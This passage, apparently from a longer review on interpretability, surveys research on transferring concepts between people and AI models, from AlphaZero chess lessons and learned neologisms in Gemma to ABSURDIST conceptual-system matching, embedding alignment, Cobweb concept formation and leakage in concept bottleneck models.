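The logic programs used rules that people could read, but AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, stores its chess knowledge as numbers in a neural network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts from these numbers and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

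Their method compares the sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers with sequences it considered and rejected. The network produces a long list of numbers, *z*, for each position in a sequence. The researchers look for another list, *v*, such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred sequence and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They keep *v* simple by favouring lists with few nonzero entries. If a plan relies on a concept such as "gaining space", *v* should measure how strongly that concept is present.

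To filter the candidate concepts, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, then tested it on new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The grandmasters never received a name or description for any concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black would want to attack it with a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead.

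| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The average is therefore much less certain than reported.

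The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison with the weaker program, which learned less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept. They acknowledge that the lessons may simply have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves, though they think players at this level do so anyway. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair.

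AlphaZero's ideas mostly combined things the players already knew in ways that went against common principles, such as not trading a queen for less valuable pieces. Learning when to set a principle aside is a smaller change than replacing a concept, but the players still found it hard. In an earlier version of the paper, Schut and colleagues (2023) noted that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another. They suspected that the players were more comfortable with their old strategies. Similarly, Shtulman and Valcarcel's students were still influenced by the idea that the sun moves.

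### New words for people and models

Chess players can learn from examples without words, but most users of a model will want to talk about what they have learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new words for this. They assume that people and models divide up the world differently. If researchers use "sentiment" for something in a network that roughly tracks whether a text is positive, readers will assume that it matches their own concept. A new word would remind them that it may not. It could also be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be worth reusing, as "doomscrolling" is.

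Hewitt and colleagues argue that a long description in existing words would be a clumsy substitute for a new word, like having to describe a house each time we mention one. They also answer the objection that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. They argue that a system better than any human is likely to have more concepts we lack, and AlphaZero is some evidence for this.

Researchers added new words to Gemma, a language model, by training only the list of numbers that represents each word, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent. The training data were prompts containing the word, paired with examples of good and bad responses. One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the length requirements when asked in ordinary English, but often did when asked with the new word. They trained another word on responses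 that Gemma had rated highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not".

In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a newer Gemma model new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, using these words in prompts moved Gemma's responses 92% of the way from its usual responses to the training examples. They also asked Gemma what the words meant, then tested each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect.

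Some of the synonyms were strange. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, Gemma produced "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of Gemini, another Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. An English speaker would not have guessed it, which supports the claim that a familiar word can have an unfamiliar meaning in a model.

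Longer descriptions in plain English, which Gemini wrote from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, did nearly as well as the new words, averaging 83%. For wrong answers, they had a stronger effect than the new word. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) got similar results with a different model in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. Their new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap to the training examples, and ordinary instructions closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instructions 85.7%. Being able to combine new words is one of the main reasons for having them, but using both together closed only 23.4% of the gap for the children's answers.

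This supports the objection that existing words are enough, but the researchers had made the training examples by giving another model English instructions, so an English description was bound to exist. In a harder case, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability, a property for which people have no everyday word. The new word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples.

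All these tests measure what models do with the words. Nobody checked whether learning one of the words helped a person predict a model's responses, which is what interpretability requires. Researchers could test this by adapting the chess study. They would give people a new word with examples of its use, then compare their predictions of the model's responses with those of people who had seen the same number of random examples.

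### When the model changes

People who have learned to work with a model may have to learn again when its developers update it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Over 150 rounds, participants decided whether to follow a program's advice, and gradually learned in which cases it tended to be wrong. After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced the program with one that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. Participant and program together did better than before if the new program was also right wherever the old one had been, but worse if it made new errors, despite its higher accuracy.

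The participants had learned facts about a program's errors, which is a milder case than conceptual change. But an update can change what a label refers to without changing the label, leaving users no sign that they need to learn anything. Shtulman and Valcarcel's results give some reason to expect that old habits would persist even if users were told about the change.

Bansal and colleagues proposed training the new program with an extra penalty for errors its predecessor didn't make, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, since an error only violates the expectations of users who encounter such cases. In simulations that treated groups of people from a data set as users, one version of the method improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for wives but worsened it by 21% for people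 listed as someone's child.

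## Simulations of translation between conceptual systems

Labeling a model's concepts with words users know, or deciding that a concept needs a new word, first requires working out which of the model's concepts match the users' own. One influential theory of meaning would make this matching impossible, because it seems to imply that two people with different beliefs share no concepts, let alone a person and a model.

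### The objection by Fodor and Lepore

Suppose Joan believes that mushrooms grow from spores, and John believes that they grow from seeds. One theory holds that a concept gets its meaning from its role, which is how it relates to the other concepts in its system. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, for example, held that concepts limit each other. "Mutton" doesn't cover living sheep or the meat of pigs, because speakers have the words "sheep" and "pork" for those. Joan connects mushrooms with spores and John doesn't, so on this theory their concepts of a mushroom have different meanings.

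The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this an objection to the theory in *Holism* (1992). Any two people differ in some of their beliefs, so if a concept's meaning depends on the whole system around it, no two people ever share a concept. Joan couldn't think that John is wrong about mushrooms, because he would have no beliefs about the things she calls mushrooms. The problem also arises for one person at two times, since learning something new changes the system. Kuhn had accepted a similar conclusion for rival scientific theories, but it is much harder to accept for everyday concepts like that of a mushroom.

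Fodor argued in 1998 that it is circular to reply that Joan's and John's concepts only need to be similar. Suppose two people have similar concepts of George Washington because they agree on many things about him. If they share the same beliefs, they already have some identical concepts, which the reply was meant to avoid. If their beliefs are only similar, someone still has to explain what makes two beliefs similar.

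### Correspondence instead of identity

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, agree with Fodor that people must be able to share concepts, since otherwise Joan and John couldn't talk to each other. But they think sharing a concept requires only correspondence. Two concepts correspond if they play equivalent roles in their systems, even if their content differs. Correspondence is stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may be similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because John's concept of a crocodile is a better match for hers.

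They wrote a program called ABSURDIST to show that one can find correspondences without assuming any shared beliefs. Its input is two tables, one for each system, that list the distance between every pair of concepts in it. A short distance means the concepts are similar. The tables don't link Joan's concepts to John's, or either person's concepts to anything in the world.

The program stores a number between 0 and 1, called a unit, for every possible match. If Joan has the concepts *q*, *r* and *s* and John has *x*, *y* and *z*, there are nine units. They all start near 0.5, and the program updates them again and again. With *C* for a unit's current value and *N* for its net input, the new value is

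*C* + *N* × (1 − *C*) if *N* is zero or positive, and *C* + *N* × *C* if *N* is negative.

A unit therefore changes more slowly as it gets close to the limit it is moving towards. The net input is

*N* = *αE* + *βR* − *χI*,

where the three weights *α*, *β* and *χ* add up to 1. The other terms are as follows.

- *E* is external similarity, meaning any evidence from outside the two systems that the concepts match, such as a shared name. In their first simulations, Goldstone and Rogosky gave it a weight of 0.
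- *R* is internal similarity. For the match *q*–*x*, the program goes through the possible matches between the remaining concepts, such as *r*–*y*. It compares the distance from *q* to *r* with the distance from *x* to *y*, and scores the comparison as *e* to the power of minus their difference. Equal distances score 1, and distances that differ by 2 score 0.14. It multiplies each score by the current value of the *r*–*y* unit, so that a comparison counts for more if *r* and *y* seem to match. It then adds up the results and divides by the number of remaining concepts in the smaller system.
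- *I* is inhibition, the average value of all units that match *q* with something other than *x*, or *x* with something other than *q*. It pushes the program towards matching each concept with only one other.

Suppose the distances are 7 between *q* and *r*, 9 between *q* and *s*, and 4 between *r* and *s*, and that *x*, *y* and *z* have the same distances in the same order. All units start at exactly 0.5, and the weights are *α* = 0, *β* = 0.4 and *χ* = 0.6. For *q*–*x*, two of the four comparisons are between equal distances and two are between 7 and 9, so *R* = 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 0.14 + 0.14) / 2, or about 0.57. The first step then gives these values.

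| Match | *R* | *I* | *N* | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q*–*x* | 0.57 | 0.50 | −0.07 | 0.46 |
| *q*–*y* | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.41 |
| *q*–*z* | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.41 |

All three units fall, but the correct one falls least. This small lead grows because the units affect each other. After the second step, *q*–*x* is at 0.44 and *q*–*y* is at 0.34. By the fourth step, the wrong matches are weak enough for *q*–*x* to start rising.

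The program thus finds a correspondence without comparing any of Joan's beliefs with any of John's, which answers Fodor's charge of circularity fairly well. Fodor could still point out that the program compares Joan's distances with John's. It therefore assumes that distance is the same relation in both systems and that both people measure it on the same scale. If all of John's distances were twice as large as Joan's, distances that ought to match would not be equal. But these assumptions are much weaker than the assumption that Joan and John share beliefs.

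### Why larger systems are easier to match

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program on artificial systems. They represented one person's concepts as randomly placed points in a square with sides of 1,000 units, and the other person's concepts as copies of those points with a little noise added to their positions. They ran the program 1,000 times for each combination of system size and amount of noise, with 4,000 updates per run.

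The program matched larger systems more reliably, even though they offer more opportunities for mistakes. With noise of 0.3%, it matched every concept correctly in fewer than 50% of runs for systems of three concepts, in 74% for five and in 92% for 15. Each concept in a larger system has more relations to other concepts, which makes it easier to identify. Similarly, someone who knows only the distances from an unnamed town to two others may confuse it with another town, but this is much less likely with 14 distances.

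At 0.6% noise, the program completely matched 23% of the three-concept systems and 17% of the 15-concept systems. A random guess would be right one time in six for three concepts and about once in 1.3 trillion times for 15. The larger systems no longer had a higher success rate, but their result was much further above chance. The program usually found either all of the matches in a system or none.

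The noise was very small. If the percentages refer to the side of the square, 0.3% is a typical shift of only three units in 1,000. Real people's concepts probably differ by much more, so these results don't show that the program could match one person's concepts to another's.

ABSURDIST can also handle some cases where one person lacks a concept that the other has. Goldstone and Rogosky imagine that Joan and John both have the concepts of a mushroom, a fungus and spores, but only Joan knows about truffles and only John knows about morels. In an example with this structure, the program matched the three shared concepts and left the other two unmatched. This is useful because a forced match between "truffle" and "morel" would hide that each person has something to learn.

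Goldstone and Rogosky say that they are not modelling how people translate. The user of ABSURDIST would normally be an observer with access to both tables, rather than Joan or John. Goldstone and Rogosky left out most of what people know about their concepts to find out how little information is enough. The program has only one kind of relation, general similarity, so it doesn't distinguish between causing something, being part of it and being used for it. These relations make up much of what Condry means by function.

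A later version removed this restriction. *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2005) describes ABSURDIST II, which accepts several kinds of relation at once. The relations can differ in strength and run in only one direction, as "causes" does. In *Connecting concepts to the world and each other*, Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky (2005) applied ABSURDIST to analogies, dictionary translation and object recognition, among other tasks.

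### What external grounding adds

Even without noise, a concept's relations to other concepts are sometimes not enough to identify it. In a system of three concepts, if *q* is equally far from *r* and *s*, swapping *r* and *s* leaves all the distances unchanged. "Left" and "right" may be an everyday example, since almost anything one can say about how "left" relates to other words is also true of "right", so a learner needs somebody to show which is which by pointing.

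Pointing, shared names and similar appearance are all forms of external grounding, which covers any part of a concept's meaning that doesn't come from its relations to other concepts. Later in their paper, Goldstone and Rogosky added external grounding in two ways.

The program first received a hint, in which one correct unit started at a higher value than the others. For systems of 15 concepts with 0.6% noise, the program got 31% of matches right without a hint. A hint that fixed only its own match would raise this to at most 35.6%, because one match would become certain and the other 14 would stay at 31%. The actual improvement was much larger because, once the program had one match, it could use the distances from that concept to identify its neighbours, and then use those to identify others. The extra benefit generally grew with the size of the system.

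They also used the external similarity term *E*, which was high if two points had similar positions in their squares. If the square's two dimensions stood for size and brightness, *E* would measure how much two things look alike. The program did better with internal similarity alone than with external similarity alone, but it did best when both had a weight of 0.2. Some shifts distort the distances between points more than their positions, while others do the reverse, so each source of information can make up for errors in the other.

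In these simulations, a concept's relations to other concepts and its links to the world support each other, though philosophers have often treated them as rival accounts of meaning. Goldstone and Rogosky computed both from the same coordinates, so the links were as accurate as the relations. A shared name can be a less reliable link than the simulated ones, since a pathologist and a patient may both say "malignant" but mean different things.

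### Matching words with pictures and sounds

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked whether real data contain enough structure for this kind of matching. They were interested in how children learn the names of things when adults rarely point and name them. A child might notice that certain animals appear together, and separately that certain words do, then use the two patterns to match words to animals.

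Roads and Love built three conceptual systems from records of what occurs together in texts, in about 9 million pictures and in about 2 million sound clips. Each concept in a system has an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for concepts that occur alongside similar things. To judge a mapping between two systems, they take the similarity of every pair of concepts in one system and of the matching pairs in the other, then calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities, which they call the alignment correlation. Because it uses ranks, the two systems don't need to have the same scale.

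For example, suppose that in texts the similarity is 0.8 between "cat" and "dog", 0.2 between "dog" and "car", and 0.1 between "cat" and "car". In pictures the similarities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct mapping gives a correlation of 1, because the three pairs rank in the same order in texts and pictures. If the word "cat" is mapped to pictures of dogs and "dog" to pictures of cats, the correlation falls to 0.5. If "dog" and "car" are swapped instead, it falls to −1. Roads and Love likewise found that swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the alignment correlation by 0.16% on average, while swapping concepts from different groups lowered it by 1.31%.

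Roads and Love then tested whether mappings with a high alignment correlation are also accurate. They sampled up to 10,000 mappings at each level of accuracy and compared alignment correlation with accuracy for texts and pictures.

| Number of concepts | Correlation between alignment and accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | .16 |
| 30 | .67 |
| 100 | .96 |
| 300 | .98 |

As in the simulations with random points, larger systems were easier to match. Adding a third system also helped, especially when there were few concepts. Children start with few words, which should make matching hard, but the words they learn earliest were easier to match than random sets of the same size.

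The mapping with the highest alignment correlation may still be wrong. Roads and Love call a wrong mapping misleading if it has a higher alignment correlation than the right one. They score sets of concepts from 0, where every wrong mapping is misleading, to 1, where none is. With texts and pictures, sets of 10 concepts scored only 0.50, and sets of 59 scored 0.945. But 59 concepts allow about 10^80 mappings, so even if only one in a million were misleading, there would be far too many to check.

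Roads and Love knew the right answers and used them to choose which mappings to sample. They left the problem of building a program that finds the right mapping to future work. Their picture system also relied on annotations of which objects each picture contained, so the pictures were already divided into human concepts. Alignment was still fairly high when they used a network that had learned from pixels without annotations. But they obtained one embedding per concept by choosing a picture from each category in a data set that people had sorted, so people had still decided what the categories were.

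### Matching human and model judgments of colour

Researchers have since run such searches on judgments by people and language models. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) used 93 colours. People had rated, from 0 to 7, how different the two colours in a pair looked. The researchers averaged these ratings separately for 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, but described the colours by the six-character codes web designers use instead of showing them.

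They then removed the names of the colours and searched for the assignment that minimizes

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is the difference between colours *i* and *j* in one set of ratings, *D*′ₖₗ is the difference between *k* and *l* in the other, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the assignment pairs *i* with *k*. The sum is small if the assignment matches pairs of colours in one set with pairs that differ by about the same amount in the other. ABSURDIST's internal similarity term rewards the same thing. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 500 times with different settings and kept the assignment with the smallest sum. They used the colour names only afterwards, to count correct matches.

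| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .77 | 91.4% |
| LAB, a standard formula for colour differences | .71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | .62 | 11.8% |
| RGB, distances between screen colour values | .60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | .57 | 7.5% |

A random assignment would get about 1% right. The LAB formula's correlation with human ratings was nearly as high as GPT-4's, but matching without names correctly matched only four of its 93 colours, compared with 85 for GPT-4. An ordinary correlation can be high because both sets of ratings treat reds as different from blues, even if they disagree about how the reds differ from each other.

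The results for colour-blind people matter for interpretability because it depends on the user. GPT-4's ratings matched those of people with typical vision for almost every colour, but matched those of colour-blind people for only one of the 93. Someone who had tested a colour model only on people with typical vision would have no reason to expect this mismatch.

The high figure for GPT-4 is limited evidence that the model has human concepts of colour, because the prompt mentioned that people had described the colours, and GPT-4 may have learned from texts how people compare them. Kawakita and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do, because they could study only its answers. They also averaged ratings over hundreds of people, which removes most individual differences. A designer matching a model with one user would have much noisier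 ratings.

### Matching the embeddings of different models

Other researchers look inside models by comparing embeddings. Much of this work responds to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as neural networks get larger and learn from more data, their representations become more alike, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

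Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested a stronger version of this idea for text. Their program, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without seeing any text that both models have processed. It is trained to produce translations that a second network can't tell from the target model's real embeddings, to roughly recover an embedding after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between embeddings.

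The researchers counted a translation as correct if it was closer to the right embedding than to any of 8,191 others. On passages like those in training, 82% to 100% of translations were correct, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, however, accuracy was 100% for some closely related models but 1% for two pairs. When one of the models was CLIP, which had learned from both pictures and text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. In one test, vec2vec needed about 50,000 embeddings from the source model, and with 10,000 it almost never found the exact match. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

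Matching pictures with text is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, found that it was possible without labels for many, but not all, of the problems they tried. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, then aligned large collections of separate pictures and captions by matching clusters of pictures with clusters of captions and refining the match. On average, 15.4% of the captions were closer to a picture than its own caption was. Chance would give 50%, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, got 0.06%. The method was therefore accurate enough to tell roughly what a picture was about, but not to find its caption. A few captioned examples improved it considerably, much as a single hint helped ABSURDIST.

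Critics doubt that models share as much structure as the Platonic hypothesis suggests. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with the size of the models, even when the models have nothing in common. Longer embeddings give higher scores by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so larger models get more chances at a high score.

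To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each picture went with a random caption, computed the score many times, and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. After the correction, the growing agreement in overall structure largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which things are each other's nearest neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports this finding, since agreement between models weakened as distances or similarities had to match more exactly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats shared neighbours and shared distances as different standards of agreement, and examines the learning conditions under which models will reliably meet each one.

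This criticism doesn't undermine the matching results, because an inflated similarity score can't make a program pick the right caption, and Schnaus and colleagues counted how often wrong captions came first. But it is a problem for methods like ABSURDIST, which rely on nearly equal distances. If a model and a user agree that a robin is closer to a sparrow than to a penguin, but not on how much closer, a program that compares distances may match the wrong birds.

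### What a match leaves out

Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that even a perfect match doesn't show what the matched concepts mean. ABSURDIST can establish that *q* goes with *x*, but an observer who knows neither Joan nor John won't learn from this that both are thinking about mushrooms. They cite the philosopher Stevan Harnad, who imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A second dictionary, entirely in Hungarian, wouldn't help this person, even if each entry had the same number as its Chinese equivalent.

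It helps if the reader already understands one of the two systems. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of company emails from a model they treated as unknown into those of a model they could use freely. For some pairs of models, they could recover some information about as many as 80% of the emails. They could read the result because they already had a tool for turning the embeddings of standard models back into text, so the translation relied on an existing link to the world.

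Users of a model are in a similar position, since one of the two conceptual systems is their own. If a program matches the model's value 17 with a doctor's concept of a cyst, the doctor has a word for that value. However, two concepts can correspond and still differ. Goldstone and Rogosky want Joan's and John's concepts of a mushroom to correspond completely, even though Joan thinks mushrooms grow from spores and John thinks they grow from seeds. This makes sense for explaining how the two can have a conversation. But the match wouldn't help Joan predict that John will buy seeds if he decides to grow mushrooms.

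Interpretability requires this kind of prediction. Value 17 may have the same neighbours as the doctor's concept but also rise whenever the scan comes from a particular machine. Someone would have to examine individual scans to discover that, as they would to check whether a translation is sound in Barbiero and colleagues' sense. A program like ABSURDIST could still save them time by suggesting which concepts to compare.

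### How Condry uses this research

Condry cites Goldstone and Rogosky only for his claim that shared language standardizes people's meanings, but their simulations don't support it. ABSURDIST compares two fixed systems, so it can't show meanings becoming more alike. It also finds matches without any shared language, and a shared word is only one possible source of external evidence.

The research is more relevant to Condry's proposal that a front end should translate a model's output for its users, though he doesn't cite it there. It suggests that designers should give users a few firmly established examples, such as scans that both the model and an expert classify as cysts, because each can help users place the concepts around it. It also counts against relying on relations alone. Condry treats a word's meaning as its relation to the system it belongs to, but Goldstone and Rogosky got their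 best results when they added information from outside the system.

His view that meaning depends on context is a problem for any program of this kind. ABSURDIST needs one fixed table of distances for each person, but people's judgments of similarity change with the situation, as in the basketball example. Designers who want to match a model's concepts with those of radiologists would therefore have to collect similarity ratings from radiologists who are reading scans, and might have to collect them again if the hospital used the model for something else.

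## Models built to reason through concepts

Some researchers build human-like concepts into a model from the start, instead of matching a finished model's concepts with those of its users. They either imitate the way people form concepts or give a neural network a list of named concepts to compute before it gives its answer. In both cases, someone has to check whether a part of the model labelled, for example, "has wings" does what the label suggests.

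### Growing a tree of concepts

In 1987, Douglas Fisher published Cobweb, a program that sorts examples into a tree of concepts without predefined categories. Each example is a list of features, such as "covering: fur, flies: yes". Each concept stores how often every feature value occurs among its members. Concepts near the top of the tree are broad, and the leaves, at the ends of the branches, are the most specific.

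Cobweb sorts each new example into a tree of concepts, starting at the top (Lian, Varma and MacLellan, 2024). It considers four changes to the concepts one level down: adding the example to an existing concept, creating a new concept for it, merging the two most suitable concepts, or splitting the most suitable one into its parts. It makes the change that gives the highest average category utility, then usually repeats the process further down the tree.

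Category utility measures how much easier it is to predict a thing's features once one knows which concept it belongs to:

*CU*(*c*) = *P*(*c*) × [*U*(parent) − *U*(*c*)]

Here *P*(*c*) is the share of the parent's examples that belong to concept *c*, and *U* is uncertainty, summed over all features. The uncertainty for one feature is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of examples with each value. A feature that all members share contributes 0, and a yes-or-no feature that divides them equally contributes 1.

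Suppose Cobweb has put a sparrow and a robin in one concept and a dog and a horse in another. The descriptions record each animal's covering, whether it flies, and whether it lays eggs or bears live young. The next animal is a bat, which has fur, flies and bears live young. Each feature now divides the five animals three to two, which gives an uncertainty of 0.97 per feature and 2.91 in total.

| Change | Calculation | Average category utility |
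|---|---|---|
| Add the bat to the dog and horse | [0.6 × (2.91 − 0.92) + 0.4 × 2.91] / 2 | 1.18 |
| Create a new concept for the bat | 2.91 / 3 | 0.97 |
| Add the bat to the sparrow and robin | [0.6 × (2.91 − 1.84) + 0.4 × 2.91] / 2 | 0.91 |

Merging and splitting also score below 1.18, so Cobweb puts the bat with the mammals. If the descriptions had recorded wings instead of eggs and live young, the top and bottom scores would swap and the bat would go with the birds. Cobweb forms its own concepts from features that someone else chooses, so it does only what Schyns and colleagues called fixed-space learning.

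*Incremental Concept Formation over Visual Images Without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) compares category utility with information gain, a measure that programs use to choose the questions in a decision tree. Information gain measures how well a question predicts one chosen label, whereas category utility measures how well a concept predicts all the features. Category utility is close to the view of Bruner, Goodnow and Austin that people keep the categories that help them predict.

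The tree also combines two of the rival accounts of concepts. A broad concept's table describes a typical member, much like a prototype, while a leaf is more like a remembered exemplar. Lian and colleagues used a 2016 version of the program to test predictions from both levels against human data. For the broader level, they chose the concept with the highest category utility on each example's path.

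One test of Cobweb used Medin and Schaffer's 1978 experiment, in which people learned to sort nine geometric figures into two categories and then classified 16, including the original nine. Cobweb's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.77 when they came from the leaves of its concept tree and 0.71 when they came from broader concepts. However, the leaves gave the right category a probability of 75% for six of the nine trained figures, while people's accuracy on the nine ranged from 78% to 97%. One figure in the experiment was close to the prototype of its category, and another was closer to individual members. People classified the first correctly 78% of the time and the second 88%. The leaves gave the right category a probability of 73.5% for the first and 75% for the second, a smaller difference, and the broader concepts gave it a slightly higher probability for the first.

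The other test used six ways of dividing eight figures into two groups, ranging from the easiest, where colour alone determines the group, to the hardest, where the groups follow no pattern. Over 24 rounds of training, accuracy based on the broader concepts rose much as people's did on five of the six tasks, with correlations of 0.84 or more, but on the hardest task the correlation was −0.38. The broader concepts better predicted which tasks people would find difficult after one round, while the leaves were better predictors after the last. Lian and colleagues suggest that Cobweb might explain how people move from prototypes to exemplars as they learn. But Cobweb has no rule for when to change levels, so a researcher can look at the results first and then choose the level that fits them.

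Researchers have since extended Cobweb to text and images. *Incremental and Data-Efficient Concept Formation to Support Masked Word Prediction* (2024) uses it to predict missing words. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) points out that category utility is the mutual information between features and concepts, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It also describes neural networks trained toward the same goal.

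These extensions can make the concepts harder to interpret. *CobwebTM* (2026) sorts documents by topic and forms concepts in much the same way as the original Cobweb, but its features are the numbers in each document's embedding. Those numbers mean little to a person, so the program afterwards selects words that are typical of the documents in each group.

### Putting named concepts inside a network

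In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) started from concepts that people had already named. Their models first compute the concepts from the input, *c* = *g*(*x*), and then compute the output from the concepts alone, *y* = *f*(*c*). For an x-ray of a knee, *g* estimates ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and *f* converts them into a grade for the severity of arthritis. For a photograph of a bird, *g* computes 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black, and *f* predicts which of 200 species the bird belongs to.

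The first stage maps pictures to a value for each concept, and the second determines how each concept contributes to the answer. As in the formal definitions of interpretability, the equations do not include the model's purpose.

Koh and colleagues trained the stages in three ways. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the values *g* predicts. In joint training, both stages learn together by minimizing the error in *y* plus *λ* times the error in *c*. A small *λ* gives priority to the final answer over the concepts.

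| Training | Error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays. It improved accuracy in another test, where the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the jointly trained concept model 48%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the network was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

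The main attraction is that a user can correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value and *f* will calculate a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with true ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, no radiologist took part in the test, and one might correct the wrong concepts or make mistakes.

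Corrections did not always help. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a small *λ*, replacing its concept values with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. This suggests that *f* used information in the values beyond the concepts they were named for.

### How concept values leak

Suppose a model gives "has wings" a score of 0.9 for sparrows and 0.8 for bats. If the scores are rounded to yes or no, both become yes, so the second stage can't use this concept to tell the animals apart. If it receives the unrounded scores, it can learn to classify anything above 0.85 as a bird and anything below as a mammal. The "has wings" score then also indicates whether the animal is a bird, which is called leakage. Marconato and colleagues found leakage when scores for shape and size also revealed position.

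A user will probably read the 0.8 as slight doubt that the bat has wings. If she changes it to 1 because bats do have wings, the output wrongly changes from the correct answer, "mammal", to "bird".

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*), where *I* is mutual information. In other words, the predicted concept *Ĉ* carries more information about the answer *Y* than the true concept *C* does. With equal numbers of sparrows and bats, the true value of "has wings" provides 0 bits of information about whether an animal is a sparrow or a bat, because both have wings. The predicted score provides 1 bit, which is enough to identify the animal.

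Within a year of Koh and colleagues' paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reported leakage in x-ray models trained with only one concept each. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while models given the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint models must therefore have encoded other information about arthritis in the concept value. Independently trained models did about as well as those given the true values, so joint training seemed to be responsible.

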